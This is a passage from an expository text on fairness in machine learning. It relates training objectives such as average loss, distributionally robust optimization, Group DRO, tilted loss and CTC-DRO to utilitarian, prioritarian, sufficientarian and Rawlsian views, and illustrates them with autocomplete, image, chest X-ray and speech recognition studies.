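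Later research has rarely tested these rules at the scale of a real keyboard. Granqvist and colleagues looked at 162 papers with federated simulations from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. The simulations had 100 clients or fewer in 142 of the papers and more than 1,000 in only six.

### The statistical price of unequal weights

Counting people equally also has a drawback unrelated to ethics. If a few of Ben's sentences carry half the weight, the result depends heavily on which sentences he happened to type.

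Suppose that all examples are independent and their losses have the same variance σ². Give phone k a total weight of λₖ, spread evenly over its nₖ examples. The weighted average loss then has variance σ² Σ λₖ²/nₖ. A plain average of N examples has variance σ²/N, so the weighted data are worth as much as

N_eff = 1 / Σ (λₖ²/nₖ)

equally weighted examples. This is the effective sample size. When λₖ = nₖ/n, it equals n, and nothing is lost. If Ana and Ben count equally, it is 1/(0.25/90 + 0.25/10) = 36, so their 100 sentences are worth only 36. With all the weight on Ben it is 10. For the Adult data, equal weights on the two groups reduce 32,561 examples to the equivalent of about 1,630.

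The same sum, Σ λₖ²/nₖ, appears in Mohri and colleagues' guarantee of how well a model will do on new data. They conclude that treating each client as a separate group may be a poor choice when there are many clients, and suggest larger groups, for example by native language or by the app in which people are typing. Larger groups make the statistics easier, but a good group average then hides anyone in the group whom the model serves badly.

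The formula applies to a fixed set of phones. To estimate how well the keyboard will work for new users, the developers also need to consider how much people differ. Ana's ninetieth sentence adds little information about anyone else. When people differ a lot, weighting each person equally can even give the more precise estimate.

### Which unit should count

The utilitarian case for averaging over examples is that someone who writes all day on a phone loses more time to bad suggestions than someone who sends a message a week. This argument holds only if the number of examples on a phone reflects how much its owner uses the keyboard.

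Often it doesn't, because the number also depends on charging habits, caps, and how many phones a person owns. It can also depend on the quality of the keyboard. Ben may send only 10 messages because the suggestions are useless in his dialect and typing is a chore. If the developers counted the messages he would send with a decent keyboard, model N would have a lower total loss than M once that number reached 21. A utilitarian who weights Ben by his present use then treats an effect of bad service as evidence that he doesn't need better service.

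Counting each person once avoids that mistake but makes a different one. Some people have little to type, and giving them equal weight makes the keyboard less accurate for people who depend on it. The count nₖ can be the same for someone who has little to write and someone who has nearly given up on the keyboard, and a person who gives up completely drops out of both averages. Developers could learn more by asking light users why they type so little, or by giving some of them a better model and seeing whether they type more.

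## Text autocomplete: average loss when badly served users leave

When someone like Ben gives up on a keyboard, the developers train the next model without his data. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modeled this feedback mathematically and argued that it makes average loss a bad training target. They proposed a replacement that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group, and tested it on autocomplete for two dialects of English. They describe their work as a direct instance of Rawls's theory of justice, with predictive accuracy as the resource to allocate.

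### Losing users round by round

The model divides users into groups, but the developers don't know what the groups are or who is in them. In each round everyone uses the current system, some people leave, newcomers arrive, and the developers retrain on whoever is there. If λₖ is the expected number of users in group k and Rₖ is the group's mean loss, then

next round's λₖ = λₖ ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

The retention function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as loss rises. The number of newcomers, bₖ, is the same in every round. A group that gets slightly worse service loses more users, so it has less weight in the next average, which can make its service worse again.

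The simplest example has two groups, each gaining b newcomers per round. Everyone in one group has the value −1 and everyone in the other has +1. The model is a single number θ, and a user with value Z has loss (θ − Z)². The mean of the users' values minimizes the average loss, so when the groups are the same size, θ is 0 and everyone's loss is 1. If the share of users with loss x who stay each round is ν(x) = e^(−x), about 37 percent stay, and newcomers exactly replace the leavers once each group has about 1.58b users. This is a fixed point, meaning that θ and the group sizes no longer change from round to round, and it treats the two groups identically.

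Suppose that by chance the +1 group is 1 percent larger than this and the −1 group 1 percent smaller. The mean moves to 0.01, which lowers the first group's loss to 0.98 and raises the second's to 1.02. Retention rises by about 2 percent in the first group and falls by about 2 percent in the second. After the next newcomers arrive, the first group is about 1.1 percent above its balanced size and the second about 1.1 percent below. The imbalance keeps growing by roughly a tenth each round, so the fixed point is unstable.

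Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general test. When k groups have equal sizes and equal losses R, the fixed point is unstable if

largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ > k(1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R)).

∇L lists how fast each group's loss changes as θ moves, here 2 and −2, and H is the second derivative of the average loss, here 2. The left side, (2² + 2²)/2 = 4, measures how strongly a change in group sizes shifts loss from one group to another. The right side, 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹, is about 3.4. It is larger when people react less to bad service or when newcomers make up more of each group. Because the left side is larger here, any disturbance grows.

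Eventually θ approaches the value of one group. That group's loss falls toward zero, so almost nobody leaves and it keeps growing. The other group's loss is near 4, so only about 2 percent of its members stay each round and it shrinks to little more than its newest arrivals. If the loss is absolute instead of squared, the best θ is the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the sizes differ, so no retention function can make the balance stable.

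### Training against the worst reweighting

Minimizing the worst group's loss would keep θ at 0 whatever the group sizes, but developers who don't know the groups can't calculate that loss. Hashimoto and colleagues instead use distributionally robust optimization, which trains the model to minimize its loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a stated range. This method reweights single examples, whereas Mohri and colleagues reweighted whole phones.

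Give each of n examples a weight wᵢ of zero or more, with the weights averaging 1. The chi-squared divergence measures how far they are from equal:

D = (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1)².

The robust loss is the largest value of (1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ that the opponent can reach while keeping D at or below a radius r, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The developers choose the model that minimizes the robust loss.

Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius to r = (1/α − 1)², where α is the smallest group's share of the data, which they have to guess. The opponent can then put all the weight on any one group, so the robust loss is at least as large as every group's mean loss. Lowering the robust loss therefore lowers the upper limit on the worst group's mean loss, without anyone having to identify that group.

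However, the ceiling can be much too high. With α = 0.1, the radius is 81. Putting all the weight on a tenth of the data gives those examples a weight of 10 and the rest 0, for a divergence of only 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. A radius of 81 lets the opponent put all the weight on the worst 1 in 82 examples, so the developers, who meant to protect a tenth of their users, may end up training for about 1 percent of their data.

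Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that if the robust loss stays below a certain level in every round, a group that starts above the minimum share stays above it. That level depends on the retention function and the flow of newcomers, and they concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

### What the loss threshold implies

The robust loss has a second, equivalent form (its dual), which is easier to train on:

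the minimum over η of C × √(average of (ℓ − η)₊²) + η.

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero, and C is a constant that grows with the radius. (C is √(1 + r) for the divergence defined above. Hashimoto and colleagues print √(1 + 2r), which fits a divergence defined with a factor of ½.) An example with a loss below the threshold η gets no weight. Above η, its weight is proportional to the excess, so with η = 0.25 a loss of 0.35 gets twice the weight of a loss of 0.30.

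In practice, developers can fix η as a setting and minimize the average of (ℓ − η)₊². The resulting welfare judgment depends heavily on the value they choose. The four models for Ana and Ben show this when the two people are weighted equally and each person's loss is treated as constant. With η = 0, the averages are those in the squared-loss column, and P is best. With η = 0.25, R is best. With η = 0.30, P and R tie at zero because neither leaves anyone with a loss above η. With η = 0.40, N also ties at zero.

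A fixed threshold above zero is closest to sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether people have enough. The formula also gives priority to the worst off among those who don't have enough. Economists use nearly the same formula to measure poverty, squaring the gap between each poor person's income and the poverty line. Giving zero weight to people whose loss is below the threshold conflicts with Parfit's priority view, which still counts benefits to well-served people. Maximin doesn't fit either, since everyone whose loss is above the threshold has some influence.

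The conclusion changes if the developers keep the radius fixed and let η adjust. Adding 0.1 to every loss then raises the best η by 0.1, so η no longer marks a level that counts as enough. If everyone within a group has the same loss and the radius is large enough, the robust loss equals the worst group's loss, which is maximin. When losses vary within groups, as they nearly always do, the robust loss puts more weight on high-loss examples from all groups, so the "worst off" are queries rather than people, as in Diaz's search tests.

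If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the opponent can only put more weight on mistakes. The robust loss then depends only on the overall error rate, so it never ranks a model with more errors above one with fewer, whoever the errors fall on. Diaz found the same for leximin.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for cases where group labels are missing, and lists this method under "Rawlsian fairness". But it formally defines that term as minimizing the variance of average utility across groups, which is open to the levelling down objection.

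### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues used a collection of tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into two estimated demographic groups, African Americans and White Americans. The paper calls the groups' dialects African-American English and Standard-American English. Hashimoto's team trained simple models that predict each word from the one before it, using 366,361 tweets for each model. They used five mixtures of tweets, with 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 percent in African-American English. For each mixture, they trained one model to minimize average loss and another to minimize robust loss, which made ten autocomplete systems.

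They then recruited 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person retyped ten tweets in one dialect with a mouse and an on-screen keyboard, helped by one of the ten systems. Fifty people tried each combination of system and dialect. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no when asked whether they would use the suggestions.

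The researchers simulated users leaving; nobody in the experiment left a service, and no system learned from the people who stayed. They used the share of yes answers as the retention rate, filled in the values between the five mixtures with a curve, and ran the equations forward. In the simulation, robust training raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slight falls for the majority dialect.

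The observed part also has weaknesses. The researchers assigned workers to a dialect by giving them tweets to copy, whatever English they spoke, but measured retention by asking whether they would use the suggestions for their "own writing task". Someone who writes Standard-American English and has just copied ten tweets in the other dialect can't tell us much about whether speakers of that dialect would stay. The satisfaction score also seems to come from a question about how happy workers were with the paid task as a whole, although the survey had a separate question about the suggestions.

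With 50 people in each cell, a difference between 0.70 and 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.08. Fitting a curve across the mixtures probably reduces this error somewhat. The error bars in the paper cover only the middle half of the resampled results, so they make the estimates look more precise than 95 percent intervals would.

Hashimoto and colleagues call the minority group's high ratings under robust training counterintuitive. Based on the workers' comments, they think people valued having slang completed more than having common words completed, a preference the training loss doesn't measure. Robust training may have helped because slang is hard to predict and therefore gets more weight, but that match between high loss and what users care about would be a coincidence. It doesn't show that the people with the highest loss were the least satisfied.

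### Keeping users and helping the worst off

Hashimoto and colleagues draw on Rawls's argument that the difference principle is stable because even the least advantaged have reason to support it. But a planner with no special concern for the worst off may also want to stop people leaving, simply to have more satisfied users in the long run. Such a planner would choose worst-case training only as a means to that end, and a different retention function could reverse the choice.

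Suppose Ana and Ben now stand for two groups that each gain b new users per round, and each user's chance of leaving in a round equals their loss. A group whose loss stays constant settles at b divided by that loss. In the long run, model M has 21.7b users, N has 12.6b, P has 8.3b and R has 7.1b. A planner who wants the most users picks M, which serves Ben's group worst. Suppose instead that 90 percent of people stay each round if their loss is below 0.29, and half stay otherwise. R then has 20b users and the other three models have 12b each, so the same planner picks R.

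The first result comes from compounding. At a retention rate of ν, a group settles at b/(1 − ν) users, which rises steeply as ν approaches 1. If the autocomplete rates held indefinitely, going from 0.70 to 0.85 would double the minority group from 3.3b to 6.7b. But with equal numbers of newcomers, a fall in the majority's retention from 0.90 to 0.85 would cancel that gain. In the two-group example with θ, the balanced state has only about 3.2b users in total, while the lopsided one grows without limit, so a planner who only counted users would prefer the collapse into the lopsided state that Hashimoto and colleagues want to prevent.

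So the shape of the retention function matters a great deal, and researchers now have some data on it. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, looked at which users of a large Japanese dating platform logged in during February 2025 and again in March. People with few matches were much more likely to leave, and the first few matches made the most difference. Maximizing total retention therefore tends to send matches to people who have few, for the same reason that a utilitarian may send money to the poor. The link between matches and retention is only a correlation, though, and people who have lost interest in the platform probably also get fewer matches.

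In a simulation based on that data, recommendations chosen to maximize retention kept the most users. A fairness rule that gave people exposure in proportion to their chances of matching kept fewer users than maximizing the total number of matches did. A company that wants to keep its users may therefore reject both the fairness rule and maximizing total matches. Retention is a strange measure of welfare on a dating site, where some people leave because they have found a partner.

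Research on platforms that need content creators as well as viewers reaches a similar conclusion. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, assume that creators drop out unless they get enough engagement. Always matching each user with the best creator then performs poorly in the long run, and they describe the better outcomes as "fairer in a utilitarian sense". Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, found that the short-sighted policy is best when growth is linear and benefits viewers equally whichever group of creators is growing. In their simulation with data from a video app, the short-sighted policy beat random recommendations, but combining it with a forward-looking policy worked best.

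The reason people leave also matters. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that if people leave because of high loss, equalizing loss keeps the groups' sizes in the same ratio as their numbers of new arrivals. Loan applicants may instead leave because the lender rejects them, even if the decision is accurate. Common fairness rules, such as equal approval rates, can make one group's share shrink over time when they equalize something other than the cause of departure. But keeping the proportions constant is a weak goal, because a system that drives out both groups equally fast also achieves it.

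These single-platform models don't cover what happens to people after they leave. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) let groups move between several services, each of which retrains on its own users. Total loss never rises in this setup, and in most stable outcomes, each group uses one service that specializes in that group. Leaving can benefit the people who leave, but some groups in the simulations fared worse after a new service joined. Even when total loss is as low as possible, the worst-off group's loss can be arbitrarily high.

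Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, are more worried about specialization. They prove that a service that learns only from its own users can end up with an arbitrarily high average loss over the whole population, even though a model that is good for everyone exists. They propose letting services also learn from the answers of rival models. The theorem covers markets where people follow a fixed preference for one service at least half the time. In the outcome it describes, everyone already uses the service that predicts best for them, so the high loss is mostly hypothetical until someone has to switch, for instance because a service closes.

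### Outliers that look like a minority

Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether Rawls was right and cite Harsanyi among his critics. They also call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the examples it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

Their most serious caveat is that the method gives more weight to examples that fit badly, whereas classical robust statistics gives them less to protect the estimate from noise. Mislabelled data, gibberish and examples planted by an attacker all have high losses, so the loss alone can't be used to tell them apart from a dialect the model handles badly. If 2 percent of the tweets are gibberish, an opponent with a radius of 81 can put all the weight on them. Training would then adjust the model to text that nobody can predict, and the model would serve real users in both groups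 worse.

This happens with real data. Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested robust training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. *Contextures* (2025) describes the experiment as having 5,049 training examples and four groups defined by race and sex. Average and worst-group accuracy were poor and fluctuated, even though the loss fell steadily. Both became good and stable after the researchers removed likely outliers, but the problems returned when they flipped 20 percent of the labels in the cleaned data.

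To fix this, they set aside the worst-fitting fraction ε of the examples at each training step and apply the robust objective to the rest. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes a similar filter as an extra "optimistic" layer. On the original COMPAS data, filtering made robust training more accurate and more stable.

But if ε is 5 percent and a dialect makes up 4 percent of the data, the filter can discard every example of that dialect if the model does worst on it. The developers then give no weight to the people they set out to protect. To choose ε, they have to guess how much of the worst-fitting data is noise, which they can't determine from the losses alone. Someone who reads the discarded tweets can usually tell, and reliable group labels help where developers have them.

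## Training for the worst-off group: images, chest X-rays and speech

Developers who have reliable group labels can calculate each group's mean loss and train the model to lower the largest one, without guessing from the losses who the minority is. This method is called group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) presented a Group DRO algorithm that works for large neural networks and tested it on two image tasks and one text task.

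### How Group DRO works

The goal is the same one Mohri and colleagues set for phones, applied here to groups. The algorithm keeps a weight q for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps.

1. Pick a group at random, and then an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
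4. Adjust the model slightly to lower the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Small differences in loss quickly become large differences in weight. Suppose Ana and Ben stand for two groups whose losses stay at 0.05 and 0.60, as under model M, and η is 0.01. One update for each group shifts the ratio of the weights toward Ben's group by about half a percent. After 1,000 updates each, his group has about 245 times the weight of hers. In a real run, the extra weight lowers the loss of Ben's group, so the shift slows down.

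### Birds, hair color and the need for regularization

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds, in which the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. They pasted 95 percent of the training waterbirds onto water backgrounds and 95 percent of the landbirds onto land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the model predicts whether someone's hair is blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men. In MultiNLI, the text dataset, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions there often contain words like "never", which gives the model another shortcut.

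With ordinary settings, Group DRO made little difference on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to get at least 99 percent of every group's training examples right, whether they were trained on the average loss or the worst group's loss. When every loss is close to zero, the average and the maximum are too, so a utilitarian and a follower of maximin would judge the networks almost the same way. The differences between groups appeared only on new pictures. On CelebA, both methods classified about 95 percent of new pictures correctly overall, but only 41.1 percent in the worst group.

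The choice of objective mattered once the models were regularized, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or penalized large parameter values up to 10,000 times more heavily than usual. A model restricted in this way gets some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which. On Waterbirds with the heavy penalty, the model trained on average loss classified only 35.7 percent of the worst group's training pictures correctly, against 97.5 percent for the model trained with Group DRO. On new pictures, the figures were 21.3 and 84.6 percent.

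That contrast overstates the advantage of Group DRO, because average training without the heavy penalty had reached 60.0 percent accuracy in the worst group. The researchers also ran a fairer comparison, tuning each method separately. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Data | Average training | Groups count equally | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
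| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

The method in the middle column changes the weights but adds no curvature. For the two image tasks, changing the weights accounts for 24 of the 28 points of improvement on Waterbirds and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. Group DRO's remaining lead on these tasks is at most about twice its standard error. Part of that lead may come from an allowance that the researchers added to the losses of small groups, because models tend to do worse on new examples from groups with little training data. MultiNLI is the only task where equal weights failed and Group DRO clearly helped.

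The average fell in every row. In 10,000 photos like the training photos, Group DRO would correctly classify 35 more blond men but make about 200 more mistakes overall, if blond men are the worst group on CelebA in both cases. A utilitarian would accept that only if mistakes about blond men did more harm than other mistakes, or if future photos contained many more blond men. It is hard to see how mislabeling a celebrity's hair color would harm anyone, or how mislabeling a waterbird would harm the bird. These experiments usefully test whether a model can avoid misleading shortcuts, but their worst-off groups are not badly off in any moral sense.

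Sagawa and colleagues also worked out when fixed weights can select the same model as maximin. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, as in many simple models), there is always a fixed weighting that gives the maximin model the lowest weighted average loss. Nobody could then tell from the model alone whether its developers followed maximin or were utilitarians with unequal weights. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the equivalence can fail. Suppose the available models give two groups losses of 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 0.6 and 0.6. Maximin selects the last model, but no fixed weighting does, because one of the other two always has a weighted average of 0.5 or less.

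### Chest X-rays

In medicine, the people in the groups have something at stake. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues trained models on two large public collections of X-rays to detect fractures, collapsed lungs, or "no finding" (nothing wrong). They compared results by race and ethnicity, sex and age.

The study compared three simple baselines with seven other methods. The baselines were ordinary average training, balanced training in which every group counts equally, and a separate model for each group. Four of the other methods push groups toward equal error rates, and three, including Group DRO, focus on people or groups for whom the model performs badly.

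None of the seven specialized methods significantly improved on balanced training for the worst-off group, on any measure. Balanced training sometimes beat ordinary average training, especially on AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. So here too, changing the weights sometimes helped, and adding curvature brought no further detectable benefit. The researchers chose the settings of every model, including the baselines, by the AUROC of its worst-off group, so even the "average" models were tuned partly to benefit the worst off.

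The worst-off group was also hard to identify. All the models did much worse on older patients, but some of that apparent loss may come from wrong labels. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that an automatic labeller had marked "no finding" and found that only 64.1 percent of those labels were correct. The labels were least reliable for patients aged 80 or over and most reliable for those under 40. Giving older patients extra weight would train the model to repeat the labeller's mistakes.

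At a fixed threshold, the ordinary model was more likely to miss illness in Black patients than in white patients, but it was also more likely to clear healthy Black patients correctly. AUROC did not differ significantly between the two groups. Whether the model served Black patients worse overall depends on how much worse a missed illness is than an unnecessary follow-up, and most people would say it is much worse.

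### Closing a gap by making people worse off

Zhang and colleagues took three of the methods that push for equal error rates and steadily increased the penalty on unequal rates. The gaps between groups eventually closed, but no group benefited. Whenever the models detected more positive cases, they also wrongly flagged more negative ones, and by the time the gaps had closed, AUROC was much lower for every group.

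This is levelling down, the basis of Parfit's objection to egalitarianism. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness researchers have come to do this without intending to, because they measure only the gap between groups. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default".

Their main example is a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can relabel some Black patients whose classification is uncertain from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by relabelling some white patients from high to low risk. This second step helps no Black patient and leaves more white patients with undiagnosed cancer.

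Ordinary accuracy targets encourage that second step. Suppose each group has 100 people with cancer, and the model finds 80 of them in one group and 60 in the other. Finding 10 more in the worse-served group causes 20 false alarms, and finding the next 10 causes another 100. Finding 10 fewer in the better-served group removes 8 false alarms. If every mistake counts equally, raising the worse-served group to 80 adds 100 mistakes, while bringing both groups to 70 adds only 12, so the developers will level down. Once a missed cancer counts more than 5.4 times as much as a false alarm, raising the worse-served group to 80 is better. In this example, the demand for equality does harm only because of the weight on missed cancers, which the developers may never have thought about.

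Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Gaps narrowed partly because the disadvantaged group improved and partly because the advantaged group got worse. The losses don't prove levelling down, since they might have been needed for the gains. Researchers usually publish only a single figure for the gap, which makes it impossible to tell whether the losses were necessary.

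They accept levelling down in a few situations. Colleges may have to cut funding for men's sports to pay for women's because money is limited. An Oregon county once stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone, to press for same-sex couples' right to marry. A medical model doesn't find one patient's tumor by missing another's, so limited resources don't justify levelling down there. They propose instead a minimum rate that the model must reach for every group, which is closer to sufficientarianism than to maximin.

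### When maximin permits such losses

Levelling down never improves the maximin score, but it sometimes leaves the score unchanged. When one group's loss rises and nobody else's changes, the score worsens only if that group's new loss is higher than the largest loss before the change. With group losses of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the best-served group's loss can rise to 0.30 without affecting the score.

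This can easily happen at the end of training. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, observes that if a worst-case optimum has a single worst-off person, the model must already be predicting as well as it can for that person. The same holds for groups. Every other group's loss can then rise as high as the worst-off group's, and the model still counts as optimal. If Group DRO puts nearly all the weight on one group, training does little to keep the other groups' losses down.

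Maximin guarantees weak Pareto optimality, which *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) defines to mean that no other model lowers every loss. In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim for their "Rawls classifier", which minimizes the error rate of the worst-off group. They show that it also minimizes a weighted sum of the groups' error rates, and conclude that no group can do better unless another does worse. But by their own theorem only the worst-off groups have positive weights in that sum, so the conclusion doesn't follow for the other groups.

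Leximin's tie-breaking avoids this problem because it always counts a change as worse if one group loses and none gains. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, explain that leximin is hard to use because training finds only approximate solutions. Suppose the lowest possible loss for the worst-off group is 0.300, which leaves the second-worst group at 0.290, but accepting 0.301 for the worst-off group would let the second-worst group's loss fall to 0.100. An error of 0.001 in minimizing the worst loss would then change the second-worst loss from 0.290 to 0.100. Diana and colleagues propose an approximate definition that avoids this instability.

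*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) considers only models on the Pareto front, where no group's loss can be reduced without raising another's, and picks the one with the smallest worst-group loss. In the example above, this rules out raising the best-served group's loss from 0.10 to 0.30 when no other group benefits. If several models on the front tie for the smallest worst-group loss, the rule accepts any of them, while leximin then minimizes the second-worst group's loss.

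Both rules exclude only losses that help nobody. They still allow a large loss for the well served in return for a tiny gain for the worst off, which was Harsanyi's objection.

### Tilted training

Another way to avoid these free losses is to stop short of maximin. Tilted training minimizes

(1/λ) ln((1/n) Σ e^(λℓᵢ)),

where λ is a positive number called the tilt. The formula approaches the average loss as λ falls toward 0 and the largest loss as λ grows. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) introduced it as a general training method, and *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) points to earlier uses in statistics and information theory. With equal weights on Ana and Ben, N is the best of the four models up to a λ of about 1.2, P from there to about 33, and R beyond that.

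The logarithm is an increasing function, so a model that minimizes the tilted loss also minimizes Σ e^(λℓᵢ), which is a sum of transformed losses. At every finite λ, a rise in anyone's loss increases this sum, so levelling down always makes the total worse. Rigobon describes the method as a continuum between utilitarian and Rawlsian designs, but every design between the two ends has the prioritarian form. As with squared loss, these designs could also be utilitarian, if harm grows exponentially with loss.

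Rigobon interprets λ as the risk aversion of someone who chooses a model without knowing whose data they will have. This interpretation is closer to Harsanyi's lottery with a risk-averse person choosing than to Rawls's own argument.

Tilting also differs from the power rule that Li and colleagues used for phones. The relative weight of two people depends on the difference between their losses under tilting, and on the ratio under the power rule. Adding 0.1 to everyone's loss therefore never changes how tilting ranks models, but it can change the ranking under the power rule. Doubling everyone's loss can change the tilted ranking but never the power ranking.

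The tilt can also be negative, so that people with high losses count for less. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, prove guarantees for this case when the training data contain noisy outliers. A negative tilt makes sense as a statistical precaution, but it would be perverse as a welfare judgment because it gives the least weight to the people whom the model serves worst.

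### Speech recognition and losses that can't be compared

Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) show in *CTC-DRO* that Group DRO can go badly wrong when the groups' training losses aren't comparable. They trained speech recognizers on sets of six languages with a standard loss called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. The model divides a recording into short slices and gives each possible character a probability in every slice. The loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all the ways the slices can spell the right transcript. Longer recordings usually have a higher loss because more probabilities are multiplied together.

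In one set, the Min Nan clips average 2.6 seconds and 3.4 characters, and the Spanish clips average 8.1 seconds and 91 characters. If a typical clip in each language had the same loss, the loss per character would be about 27 times higher in Min Nan than in Spanish. An ordinary model made 60.8 character errors per 100 characters in Min Nan and 1.8 in Spanish, yet Bartelds and colleagues found that Group DRO gave extra weight to Spanish because of its many long recordings. Some languages are also harder to transcribe than others, and if one language's loss always stays highest, that language eventually gets all the weight.

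The corrected method, CTC-DRO, makes two changes. Each training batch contains about 50 seconds of audio from a single language, and the weights depend on the batch's total loss, so clip length affects them less. The method also replaces the exponent ηL in the weight update with ηL/(q + α), where L is the language's loss, q its current weight and α a constant. This slows the growth of weights that are already large.

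If the weights settle, each language's weight q plus α is proportional to its loss L. With a small α, a language with twice the loss gets about twice the weight, whereas under Group DRO the language with the highest loss would get all of it. Weighting each language by its loss pushes the model in the same direction as minimizing the sum of squared losses. CTC-DRO with a small α is therefore closer to a prioritarian rule than to maximin, even though its purpose is to help the worst-served language.

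The table shows results for XLS-R, one of the study's two speech models, with an hour of training data per language. It gives character errors per 100 characters for the worst-served language, with the average over the six languages in brackets. The figure can exceed 100 because the model can insert extra characters.

| Set | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9 (25.2) | 78.4 (30.0) | 57.6 (22.5) |
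| 2 | 68.8 (19.0) | 58.8 (21.6) | 45.0 (15.8) |
| 3 | 33.2 (17.0) | 38.0 (25.1) | 32.2 (17.7) |
| 4 | 29.7 (14.6) | 25.6 (18.6) | 24.2 (13.7) |
| 5 | 114.8 (29.9) | 92.9 (36.8) | 71.5 (23.8) |

Group DRO raised the error for the worst-served language in seven of the 14 combinations of model and data, and raised the average error in all 14. CTC-DRO lowered the error for the worst-served language in all 14. Its largest gain was for Cantonese in the setup with more training data, where the error fell from 97.2 to 51.4. The small gain on the third set is probably noise, since over four repeated runs CTC-DRO was slightly worse there with XLS-R and slightly better with the other model, MMS.

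Dividing each loss by the length of the clip or transcript did not work. On the first set with MMS, it raised Group DRO's worst error rate from 86.6 to 91.5 or 170.7, depending on which length the researchers used. They think this happened because the division reduces the influence of long recordings, from which the model can learn the most.

CTC-DRO reduced errors in some languages but increased them in others. With MMS on the fifth set, errors in Japanese fell from 90.0 to 57.5, but they rose from 30.2 to 39.2 in Hebrew and from 5.4 to 10.9 in German. The average over languages still improved slightly. Japanese speakers gained a great deal, so this isn't levelling down, but someone still has to decide whether their gain justifies the losses to Hebrew and German speakers.

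Error rates are easier to compare than CTC losses, but which language is worst off can still depend on the error rate used. For CTC-DRO with MMS on the fourth set, Urdu had the highest character error rate and Western Mari had the highest word error rate. Bartelds and colleagues say the ideal training loss would measure only the loss above the unavoidable minimum for each language. That would direct effort to where it can help, but it changes the moral question, because people whose language is hard to transcribe still get bad transcripts even if no model could do better.

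### Does Rawls's principle apply to error rates?

Rigobon, Shah and colleagues, and Hashimoto's team all attach Rawls's name to worst-case training. One objection is that the difference principle governs a society's basic structure and compares people's shares of primary goods, not their error rates. By that measure, some of the older patients in the X-ray study were presumably well off.

A defender could reply that some models do help to run the basic structure. If every lender used the same credit model, or a government used one model to decide who gets benefits, its errors would affect people's incomes and opportunities throughout society, which is a good reason to judge such a system by Rawls's principles. Those principles would require looking at how the whole arrangement, including interest rates, appeals and taxes, affects the least advantaged, rather than minimizing the largest error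 rate. Basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity would also take priority over improving the position of the least advantaged. Rigobon acknowledges this priority, assumes for simplicity that society already meets both conditions, and doubts that it does.

The argument is stronger when applied to many systems together. One bad speech recognizer is a nuisance, but people have fewer opportunities than others when recognizers don't work for their language on their phones, at the bank and in government offices. But this concern is about the same people losing out repeatedly, which comparing groups within one system can't show.

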